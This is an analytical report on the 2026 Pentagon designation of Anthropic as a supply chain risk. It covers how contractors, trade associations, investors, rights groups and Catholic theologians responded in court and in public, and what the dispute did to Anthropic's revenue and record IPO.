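OpenAI and Google stood to gain business if Anthropic lost it. Companies that sold products built with Claude to the Pentagon could expect mainly costs, and Anthropic's investors had billions of dollars at risk. Some contractors dropped Claude at once, while several large suppliers said nothing at first. Microsoft, trade associations and a group of investors objected in court. By December, Anthropic had grown enormously and sold shares to the public. But Judge Lin had suspended the broadest part of the ban within a month, so this growth is weak evidence of what a ban on all dealings with Anthropic would have done.

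### Who complied, who objected and who said nothing

Some contractors gave up Claude before any formal order required it. The week after Hegseth's announcement, the journalist Barbara Booth reported that defense contractors were dropping Anthropic's technology. One person she interviewed said that companies with large defense contracts are "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements." Their caution makes sense because misjudging a Pentagon rule could lose them a contract, which is worse than losing some time and money on an unnecessary switch of AI models. Hegseth's post could therefore change what companies did even where he had no power to give them orders.

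Lockheed Martin, the Pentagon's largest contractor, said it would "follow the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look for other suppliers of language models. It expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier, according to O'Brien and Toropin. Lockheed needs the Pentagon far more than it needs Anthropic, so its statement is weak evidence that it supported the ban. The statement does show that at least one very large contractor thought it could replace Claude without much trouble. Companies that mainly sell software were in a different position.

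Amazon, Google and Nvidia had more to lose. Amazon and Google owned parts of Anthropic and rented it computing power, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) notes that Anthropic depended on Nvidia's chips. All three also wanted military business. None of them immediately responded to Axios' request for comment on 27 February, the day Ball predicted that they would have to divest. They had only hours to respond, so this is weak evidence of what they thought. But silence suited them, because objecting publicly could have annoyed the administration and supporting the ban would have damaged their investments. On 1 May all three appeared on the Pentagon's list of suppliers for classified networks.

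Microsoft filed a brief under its own name in the California case, arguing that a ban on Anthropic would hurt Microsoft's business and could discourage the defense industry from investing in AI, according to Gerut (2026), in *‘Attempted corporate murder’*. Microsoft had business at stake because it sells software to the Pentagon and also works with Anthropic. It was also on the list of 1 May, so supporting Anthropic in court did not shut it out of classified work.

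Anthropic's investors were divided, and most kept their opinions private. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) cites an investor who said some backers feared the company would look hostile and anti-American. Several others said that investors who disagreed with Amodei were reluctant to challenge him even in private, because he firmly controlled the company and it was many investors' most valuable holding. Some backed Anthropic whatever it decided, partly because so little of its revenue came from the government.

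### How a designation spreads from one contract to the next

Four trade associations, many of whose members sell to the government, gave the fullest account of what the designation meant for contractors. They were TechNet, a network of technology executives; the Software & Information Industry Association; the Computer & Communications Industry Association; and the Information Technology Industry Council. They filed a short brief in the D.C. Circuit in March and a longer one, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), on 22 April. Filing through an association lets companies object without signing their own names.

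The associations explained why even the § 4713 designation has broad effects, though it covers only work on Pentagon contracts. Federal regulations require a standard clause about supply chain risks in nearly every government contract. Once a designation applies to a contract, the clause covers anything the contractor uses to perform the work, including tools used to build its product. A company that has never sold Claude to the Pentagon still has to find out whether Claude is "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract."

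A company that sells the Pentagon a program for tracking spare parts may have used Claude to write some of the code and to look for flaws. It may also have bought a component from another company that used Claude in the same way, so it has to ask its suppliers whether they used Claude too. The associations said that contractors often cannot tell which lines of code Claude helped to write, and that nobody can cleanly remove those lines once they are part of a larger program.

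Under the designation, a contractor bidding for new work must ask for a waiver or redesign its product without Claude. For an existing contract, it must tell the Pentagon what it is doing about the risk, wait to see whether the Pentagon changes the contract, and then modify the product if necessary. It may have to repeat this for every contract.

The Pentagon's memorandum of 6 March also told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days, and required contractors to certify in writing within 180 days that they had complied. Only the chief information officer could grant an exemption, which had to be temporary, and the office requesting it had to show that no workable alternative existed. But the associations said officials were in practice asking contractors to start complying within days or weeks. Some members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude with something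 equally secure, and many had found no good substitute for certain tasks.

The associations' account is plausible but hard to check. They wrote that the government's actions had already led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray," but they named no company and gave no dollar figures. Lockheed's confidence that it could manage without Claude does not contradict them, because a company that uses several models for office work can switch more easily than one whose product contains code written with Claude. But if Claude is as hard to remove as the associations say, the military has more reason to care about the conditions Anthropic attaches to its use. The America First Policy Institute made a similar argument the next day.

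The associations also worried about Hegseth's original ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. They asked whether a cloud company that offers Claude among dozens of other models counts as a partner of the military, and whether it would have to stop offering Claude to customers with no connection to the government. These questions were less urgent by late April than in early March, because Lin had suspended the ban. But the government was appealing her order, so a company planning a product years ahead could not be sure that the ban would not return.

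### What the associations asked the court to do

The associations asked the D.C. Circuit to grant Anthropic's petition and set aside the § 4713 designation. Their best legal argument was that Hegseth had used a narrow power in the 2018 supply chain law to get the effect of a broader one without following its procedure. Under the broader power, the defense secretary can keep a product out of all of the department's purchases, but he must first consult the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress set up to study such risks, and give the supplier 30 days to respond. Section 4713 applies to a single purchase or a class of purchases, but Hegseth applied it to all of Anthropic's products and all of the Pentagon's purchases.

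This argument does not require proof that Hegseth wanted to punish anyone. Government lawyers could answer that a class of purchases may be very large, and that § 4713 makes an exception for urgent cases. The associations argued that even in an emergency, the law requires officials to consider milder measures and to give notice as soon as practicable afterward.

The associations also appealed to the way the government usually buys software. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, because this is faster and cheaper than commissioning custom ones. Such products normally come with the seller's standard terms. The associations argued that if a disagreement over those terms can end in a supply chain risk designation, companies will hesitate to sell to the Pentagon at all. The preference for commercial products does not oblige the Pentagon to accept any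 particular terms, but the associations objected to what it did after failing to get the terms it wanted.

The associations argued that the security concern was a pretext, quoting a declaration in which Emil Michael said the Pentagon was still working with counterintelligence and law enforcement officials to assess whether Anthropic's models "may contain technical exploits," possibly planted by foreign nationals. The associations took this to mean that the Pentagon had found nothing. A government may reasonably investigate before it has proof, but Hegseth had already called the risk urgent enough to skip advance notice.

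Their free-speech argument was weaker. They called Claude an "expressive product" and argued that forcing contractors to remove it would interfere with the contractors' own speech. By that reasoning, almost any rule about which software contractors may use would raise a constitutional question.

The request failed when the court upheld the designation in September, so military contractors still had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work.

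### App developers and investors in court

The App Association, which represents small software developers, filed its own brief in support of Anthropic on 17 March. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that it filed again on 22 April, with a brief of the same length. Rules like those the trade associations described are particularly hard on small companies. A large contractor can pay lawyers and engineers to check its products for Claude, but a company with ten employees may find it easier to stop using Claude or give up military customers.

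The investors' brief drew more attention. The Freedom Economy Business Association led it, and the first signers included Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Mission Driven Finance and Investor Advocates for Social Justice. In April the American Federation of Teachers and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined a second version in the D.C. Circuit. Many of these organizations invest for social purposes as well as for profit. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, signed neither version, so the brief is weak evidence of what the main funders of AI development thought.

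In California the same group quoted Ball's phrase "attempted corporate murder," and Judge Lin brought up the phrase at a hearing on 24 March. According to Gerut, she said she did not know "if it's murder," but "it looks like an attempt to cripple Anthropic." She was troubled that the measures did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern," since the Pentagon could have just stopped using Claude. She ruled for Anthropic two days later.

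### How much did Anthropic expect to lose?

The government's own spending on Claude was tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue of about $14 billion a year. Contracting records examined by Bloomberg show the Pentagon paid Anthropic $2 million in 2025. The State Department's first deal for Claude, in February 2026, was worth $19,000, and the General Services Administration's agreement cost a nominal $1.

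The much larger danger to Anthropic was that other customers would leave. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it would be "a death blow" if the Pentagon really cut Anthropic off from every company that did business with the military. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, expected the courts to reject any such attempt "quite quickly."

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency order suspending the § 4713 designation. It gave the judges evidence that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Six days earlier, Amodei had assured customers that the designation did not affect "the vast majority" of them. Both statements could be true, because Amodei was describing what the letter legally required, while the estimate allowed for customers who might leave out of caution or to avoid trouble with the administration.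 But both also served Anthropic, which wanted customers to stay calm and had to convince the judges that it would suffer serious harm without the order.

The estimate was a forecast, and its range was very wide. A company of Anthropic's size could have absorbed a loss of $200 million with little trouble, but losing several billion would have hurt it badly. The judges were not persuaded to intervene.

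Few cancellations are public apart from that of the Pentagon's own agreement. By mid-June the Pentagon said that two-thirds of its AI workflows had moved off Anthropic's technology, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. Lockheed turned to other suppliers, and by April a few companies outside the defense industry had become reluctant to work with Anthropic. Private companies seldom announce why they have dropped a supplier, so Anthropic probably lost more business than this, but the publicly known cancellations don't come close to billions of dollars.

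### A million sign-ups a day

Ordinary users, by contrast, signed up for Claude in large numbers, with more than a million joining every day in the first week of March, Anthropic told O'Brien and Toropin. Claude passed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to become the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. The two reporters attributed the surge to people who sided with Anthropic's moral stance, and the timing makes this likely. Some people may also have first heard of Claude through the widespread news coverage of the dispute.

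The financial value of the surge is much less clear. Anyone can sign up for Claude without paying, and Anthropic did not say how many of the new users bought subscriptions or were still using the app a few months later. The company also earns its money mainly from businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to an early focus on them. A million new users a day showed striking public support, but they could not have made up for the loss of many large corporate customers, had that happened.

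### Revenue from January to September

The harm they feared was not large enough to be visible in Anthropic's accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives reported revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), puts revenue for July to September at $17 billion, compared with $1.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, which implies revenue of roughly $11.6 billion from April to June.

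Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, at about 144%. The ban, which was most threatening in March, does not seem to have had much to do with the slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions customers' dislike of several new Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

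A different government measure may have hurt sales more. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by turning both off for all customers. The department later lifted the restrictions. The published figures do not make it possible to separate the effect of this episode on summer revenue from that of the February dispute.

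Rozenshtein had worried most that Anthropic would lose the data centers it needs, and the computing contracts are better evidence about that. Augment lists a commitment of more than $100 billion involving Amazon's cloud business and a reported contract with xAI worth $1.25 billion a month. Both suppliers also work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's post of 27 February would have forbidden both arrangements, so the suppliers evidently did not expect anyone to enforce it.

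### The stock market listing

Investors kept putting money into Anthropic throughout the dispute. In late May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The valuation was two and a half times what it had been in February and exceeded OpenAI's for the first time. Amazon, which Ball had expected would be forced to sell its Anthropic stock, instead raised the stock's stated value by $50.5 billion in the second quarter (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

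Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that this was the largest IPO on record. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, according to two Fortune articles.

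Anthropic had disclosed the dispute to buyers in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors, which it made public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages discuss risks. One is that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Anthropic warned that customers might delay or decide against purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

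Reuters had seen the prospectus earlier that month. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), carried by Business Standard, quotes the prospectus on Trump's order and the designation: Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events."

Companies fill these pages with everything that could go wrong, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for hiding a danger. The warnings therefore do not show that Anthropic's managers expected heavy losses. But Anthropic used the word "may" eight months after the ban. If the designation had already cost billions of dollars, the company would probably have described those losses as well as the risk of more.

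The new shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic give in to the Pentagon. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A company controlled by Amodei and the other founders holds this share, so investors who dislike the two restrictions cannot outvote the founders on those matters. A separate trust chooses the majority of the board.

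### Does Anthropic's growth prove the critics wrong?

It does not refute Ball or Bullock, because both were predicting what would happen if Hegseth succeeded, and he did not. His threat had any legal force for less than four weeks. Many lawyers were saying during that time that a court would stop him, so companies had little reason to end important contracts.

Anthropic's growth is a fairer test of the narrower designation, and Zvi's March forecast that the company would lose only a tiny fraction of its revenue looks more accurate than the upper end of its own estimate. But even this test is not very precise. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the designation had cost it another $2 billion, its revenue would have been about 6% higher without the dispute, and nobody could have predicted the year's revenue accurately enough to notice the difference.

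Anthropic may also have been able to replace lost customers easily. Demand for Claude was so strong that the company had to rent computing power from Musk, who had recently called Anthropic evil. When a supplier is short of capacity, a canceled contract makes room for another customer. The same designation could have done far more damage to a company struggling to find buyers, or to Anthropic in a worse year.

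The dispute may even have helped Anthropic's business in some ways, through the publicity in March and admiration for Amodei's refusal. The net effect could therefore have been positive or negative, and the company's accounts cannot show which.

### Did investors abandon other American AI companies?

On the whole, investors kept putting money into American AI, although Ball had said he could not recommend investing in it at all. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), although investors may have promised some of that money before the ban. By June Google was planning to raise $80 billion, partly to build more computing capacity for AI. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, sold $75 billion of shares to the public, and OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing, AllMind reports. Axios wrote in early June that three American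 companies might go public that year at valuations above $1 trillion, which no company had done on a US exchange.

These sums show that investors did not abandon American AI in general. They are weaker evidence about the particular fear behind Ball's warning, that the government might destroy a company for refusing its terms. OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted "all lawful purposes," so their investors had no such dispute to worry about. Anthropic is a better test because it refused, and investors still bought $81 billion of its shares while the § 4713 designation was in force. By then, however, Lin had twice ruled against the government, and Trump had begun to speak more kindly of the company.

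The effect on small companies is harder to see. A startup that hopes to sell to the Pentagon might now choose a model other than Claude, or accept terms it would once have refused, and neither decision would appear in funding totals. Nor can we tell from four companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more whether investors became warier of new defense startups that limit how the military may use their products.

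## What did human rights groups, civil liberties groups and churches object to?

Unlike contractors and investors, rights groups and churches had little money at stake. Some objected to weapons that kill without a human decision, some to using AI to watch Americans, and some to punishing a company for what it had said. Several supported Anthropic in court. Others would not take its side because they thought its two restrictions allowed far too much.

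### Human Rights Watch on autonomous killing

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) appeared on 3 March, four days after the ban. The organization called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms "a clear sign" that the military was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on its weapons.

Human Rights Watch argues that a fully autonomous weapon would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because it cannot detect subtle clues to people's intentions. The weapon's software is also opaque and unpredictable, which would make it hard to hold any operator or developer responsible for a wrongful death. Biases in the software could put some people, including women, people of color and people with disabilities, at greater risk.

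Amodei shared the worry about mistakes and had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. More reliable weapons would endanger fewer civilians, but somebody would still have to answer for any remaining mistakes. Anthropic therefore could not resolve Human Rights Watch's objection about accountability by building a better model.

Its evidence about the Pentagon's intentions was weaker. It wrote that Hegseth's January memorandum on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement that weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment. But that requirement comes from a separate Pentagon directive. Senator Rosen could still cite the directive in late April, and Trump did not order it rewritten until June. The Pentagon's refusal of a supplier's terms also does not prove that it planned to build the weapons those terms ruled out. Better evidence was Emil Michael's statement that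 he wanted a partner to help him compete with autonomous Chinese drones.

The organization also criticized Hegseth that spring when he promoted a new autonomous warfare command. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that caring only about "maximum lethality" was "inherently incompatible with civilian protection."

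Human Rights Watch made its demands to governments, not the courts. It asked diplomats meeting in Geneva that week to support and strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. By late May, 130 states had backed a binding agreement of some kind, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

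In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to begin negotiations at a conference in November. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

The conference failed to start those negotiations. It needed consensus, so one country could block a text that most others supported. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling its contents or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the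 outcome to American and Russian opposition.

### How agencies buy what they would need a warrant to demand

On 16 March the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two nonprofits that work on privacy, submitted a brief to the D.C. Circuit. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supports in detail Amodei's claim that the government can watch Americans on a large scale without breaking the law. It does not address autonomous weapons.

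In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to demand seven days of location records from a phone company. But government agencies, which are major customers of data brokers, can often buy similar records from them. Brokers obtain the records from the many phone apps that track where their users go, combine them with information from websites, credit bureaus and public files, and sell detailed profiles.

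The main privacy statutes barely regulate this market. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from companies that carry messages or store data for customers, but it does not cover data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of spying but does not explicitly mention buying data, and the Pentagon maintains that FISA does not apply to such purchases.

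The ACLU and CDT documented purchases by several parts of the Pentagon:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search them.
- US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.
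- Military customers bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid developers to put its tracking code in their apps. These included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
- The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and three other Pentagon agencies bought records of internet traffic that can reveal which websites someone visits.

Paul Nakasone, who later opposed the designation of Anthropic, signed the letter acknowledging the National Security Agency's purchases. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has said the same information would be top secret if spies had collected it by traditional means.

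Officials could argue that none of this breaches the Fourth Amendment. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has suggested that the seller's consent might be enough, even if the person the records describe never agreed. Jeff Dean's view that mass surveillance is unconstitutional would rule out much of this if the courts adopted it, but the agencies had not adopted it.

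### What AI adds to purchased records

A few points in a purchased set of location records are often enough to identify a phone's owner, even if the set includes no names or phone numbers, because hardly anyone else sleeps at the same address and works at the same office. An investigator could always have worked this out for one phone, but an AI system can do it for all the phones in a set, which may number in the thousands, and add what each owner reads, posts and buys.

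The ACLU and CDT wrote that this work once took dozens of analysts weeks or months, so the labor required protected most Americans even where the law did not. Large language models are especially useful for it because they can combine records in different formats, such as coordinates, browsing histories and ordinary text.

The groups also described tools already in use. Customs and Border Protection analyzes drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department uses AI to search social media for people with alleged terrorist sympathies. Police in the United States have also wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after facial recognition software misidentified them.

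These examples mostly concern other agencies and other kinds of AI, and the groups did not show that the Pentagon had used Claude this way or planned to. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's technology for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in American law. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes him alongside Guariglia, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Guariglia thought people should look at what the government can already do, because "use cases tend to come later."

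Daniels may have been right about the Pentagon's plans, but the ACLU and CDT found the restrictions he relied on inadequate. His view is also hard to reconcile with the report that Michael's final offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of purchased data on Americans.

### Why "lawful" did not reassure the ACLU

The ACLU and CDT argued that even where a privacy law applies, the government has often read it in ways few people would expect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress let the government collect business records "relevant" to certain investigations. Officials secretly decided that nearly every American phone record was relevant, because some might prove useful later. The National Security Agency collected these records for almost a decade. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

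The words "targeted" and "incidental" cause similar problems. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government has nearly 300,000 such targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages that Americans send to those targets. Officials call collecting the Americans' messages "incidental", but the agencies keep them for years and can search them without a warrant. A Pentagon manual also counts information as "publicly available" if anyone can buy it.

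People who suspect the government is watching them have trouble challenging the surveillance in court. They usually cannot prove that the government collected their data, and courts may dismiss their lawsuits for that reason. If they do find evidence, the government can argue that a trial would reveal state secrets.

Several of these examples are more than ten years old and became public only through leaks, so they cannot show how the Pentagon would interpret an AI contract in 2026. But they support the groups' main point that "all lawful purposes" offers little protection when an agency decides in secret whether its own plans are lawful.

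The ACLU and CDT described this surveillance to show that Anthropic had spoken about a matter of great public concern, and the First Amendment strongly protects such speech. The judges did not have to decide whether any of the surveillance was legal. The groups asked the court to suspend the § 4713 designation, but it declined in April. In June the ACLU and other groups made a similar argument to Judge Lin, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). The ACLU also wants Congress to close what it calls the "data broker loophole." That would be a more lasting remedy than a contract, and some of the bills in Congress would partly provide it.

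### Was Anthropic punished for its speech?

On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, five organizations with very different politics filed a joint brief in California. They were the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), which defends free speech; the Electronic Frontier Foundation; the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank; Chamber of Progress, a progressive technology industry coalition; and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. Their lawyers came from Perkins Coie, a firm that Trump had targeted with an executive order in 2025.

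The groups argued that the government had violated the First Amendment in two ways. One argument was that Claude is "fundamentally expressive" because it explains, argues and refuses. People at Anthropic choose the values and safeguards that shape its answers. The groups compared this to social media companies' choices about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). They reasoned that if those choices are expression, the Pentagon cannot force Anthropic to change what Claude will say or refuse.

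This argument is weaker because the Pentagon was a customer. A buyer who asks for a different product is not normally censoring the seller, who can decline the order. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, which also supported Anthropic, conceded that the Pentagon could have ended the contract over the company's views. It is also debatable whether a contract term against using software in a weapon expresses an opinion or only limits what the buyer may do.

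The charge of retaliation does not depend on whether Claude's answers count as speech, because Amodei's public statements plainly do. The groups pointed out that Hegseth had called Anthropic "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and wanted to replace it with a more "patriotic" supplier. They cited court decisions against Trump's orders punishing law firms, and a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing someone for their views. They argued that the designation put similar pressure on Anthropic's customers and partners.

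The groups overstated their case by writing that the Pentagon had admitted to retaliation, which government lawyers denied. But they had more evidence than the tone of Hegseth's post, since Michael's memo had cited the company's hostility in the press. Judge Lin addressed the retaliation claim in her rulings.

The five groups also argued that AI surveillance would itself restrict speech, because people who think the government is watching them say less. They cited a 2016 study by Elizabeth Stoycheff on how knowing about the National Security Agency's monitoring affected what people would say on Facebook. They also cited a paper by Simon Lerman and colleagues, published the same month as the ban, that describes how language models can identify anonymous internet users on a large scale. This was the most direct evidence they cited that a system like Claude, and not just AI in general, could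 be used to unmask critics of the government.

In June the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) and the same four partners filed again, asking Lin to decide the case in Anthropic's favor without a trial.

### Were Anthropic's limits too weak?

Some human rights groups thought the case focused on the wrong weapons. On 13 March the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Tech Justice Law filed a brief in California that supported neither side. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) quotes Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law, who warned against letting "Anthropic's meager restrictions" set the standard for AI safety.

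The groups were concerned with the "kill chain," the steps by which a military identifies someone as a target, tracks them and kills them. They argued that AI can search intelligence data and recommend targets in seconds, work that once took days or weeks. A human officer may still approve every strike, which is all Anthropic's restriction on weapons requires, but an officer who must approve targets as fast as a computer proposes them has little chance to notice that one is a family home.

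The groups argued that this kind of warfare breaks three rules of international humanitarian law. A military must distinguish combatants from civilians, must not cause civilian harm disproportionate to its objective, and must use only the force that a legitimate objective requires. They wrote that Claude was already helping the Pentagon commit war crimes in Iran, and that Anthropic's executives could face prosecution.

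Anthropic's description of its policy did little to address these objections. Lawfare noted that Anthropic wrote in its complaint only that the policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight." That wording does not specify how much oversight is enough. In June, Amodei said that using Claude in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, would not have broken the company's limits. His remark confirms that a terrible attack could fall within Anthropic's terms as long as a person made the decision, though it does not establish that the military used Claude in that strike.

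The accusation about Iran is harder to assess. The groups cited an estimate of more than 1,200 civilian deaths, but that figure covers the whole campaign, including strikes in which Claude may have played no part. The military used Claude in operations against Iran, but not to target military infrastructure, if Michael's testimony to Senator Kelly was accurate. Michael had a reason to make the contract sound restrictive, however, because he was defending the decision to drop Anthropic.

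Critics found gaps in the surveillance restriction too. Batt said it permitted the mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States, millions of whom live there permanently. The ACLU and CDT, though they supported Anthropic, noted reports that the company had not objected to Claude being used on information collected under FISA, which may include messages between Americans and targets of Section 702. The two groups wrote that this "invites important questions" about what Anthropic meant by mass domestic surveillance.

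Anthropic answered on both subjects that it had never meant to stop ordinary military and intelligence work, including lawful foreign intelligence and partially autonomous weapons. This is consistent with the two restrictions but leaves the use of Americans' messages unexplained. A program aimed at foreigners can still collect an enormous number of Americans' messages, the kind of result Amodei said he feared.

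The groups also objected to letting a company set the limits at all. Michael De Dora of Access Now said that "neither a tech company like Anthropic nor the Department of War" gets to define lawful targeting for itself. The Pentagon agreed that a company should not define it. Amodei also accepted part of the argument, since he had said that the law needed to catch up with AI. A company's policy can protect people in the meantime, but the company can change it at any time, and it does not bind competitors that accept "all lawful purposes."

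The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Anthropic's line in the sand* is more favorable. It praises the company for insisting on a debate but doesn't treat its position as the final word. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, published on 16 June 2026, goes much further and calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. Anthropic could not have met that demand and kept the military work it wanted.

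Eight days later, the four groups filed again, joined by the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO). They still supported neither side and argued that both the administration and the technology companies have obligations to protect civilians, according to Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026).

### The Catholic theologians' brief

Fourteen Catholic scholars filed a brief in California on 13 March supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the company "was acting as a responsible and moral corporate citizen" and did not threaten the supply chain, according to The Good Newsroom's *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown* (2026). The Faith Family Technology Network also filed a brief in the litigation.

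The theologians supported both restrictions but considered them a minimum. Unlike Amodei, who objected mainly because current models are unreliable, they opposed lethal autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable," The Good Newsroom reports.

The Catholic objection rests on the belief that only a human being can make a moral decision to kill. A machine might choose the same target as a conscientious officer, but it has no conscience and cannot bear guilt. Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, an interview about the case with the theologian Charles Camosy, has this contrast in its title. National Catholic Register's *Anthropic's Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate* explains that the Vatican had opposed autonomous weapons well before the ban.

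The theologians also took their argument to the D.C. Circuit. *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026) cites the Holy See's calls for a moratorium on AI weapons. It also cites the part on respect for the truth in the Catechism, the Church's summary of its teaching. That part tells Catholics to respect other people's private lives, which gives the objection to surveillance a religious basis too. The theologians asked the judges to support "defined normative boundaries" for AI in war, according to Spirit FM's *Catholic moral theologians urge federal court to support 'clear boundaries'*.

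Someone who does not share the theologians' faith could still accept their point about conscience, since many secular opponents of these weapons make a similar one. Michael's examples test that point. The theologians could allow a laser to shoot down unmanned drones without a human decision, because it kills nobody, but they could not allow an autonomous weapon to attack soldiers, even if refusing meant losing a battle. Catholic teaching could not help the judges decide whether Hegseth had followed the procurement statutes. The brief was more useful as an answer to his charge that Anthropic had acted out of arrogance and betrayal.

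Some of Anthropic's Catholic supporters already knew the company well. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who joined the brief, had reviewed the "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Religion News Service's *Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope’s new encyclical on AI* (2026) describes how he and Father Brendan McGuire, who had once worked in technology, took part in meetings at Anthropic that grew to include other religious leaders. McGuire (2026) wrote on 18 March that the dispute deserved "a moral reckoning, not just a political one."

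The Vatican had its own connection to Anthropic through Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of its department for culture and education. Anthropic thanks him in the constitution's acknowledgments (Taboada Castillo, 2026, *Is AI Claude christian?*). These contacts gave the men a better understanding of Anthropic than most outsiders had, but they also make McGuire and Green less independent judges of its conduct.

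### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

In late February, before Trump announced the ban, the Vatican told the UN's Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the use of AI in weapons had helped bring humanity to "a critical juncture," Crux reported. On 15 May, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI and human dignity in general. It covers some of the same issues as the dispute but was not a response to the ban.

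Leo's position on weapons is close to that of the theologians. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* reports his warning that handing lethal decisions to machines could speed up the "dehumanization" of politics and war. Human Rights Watch quotes his call for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on military AI.

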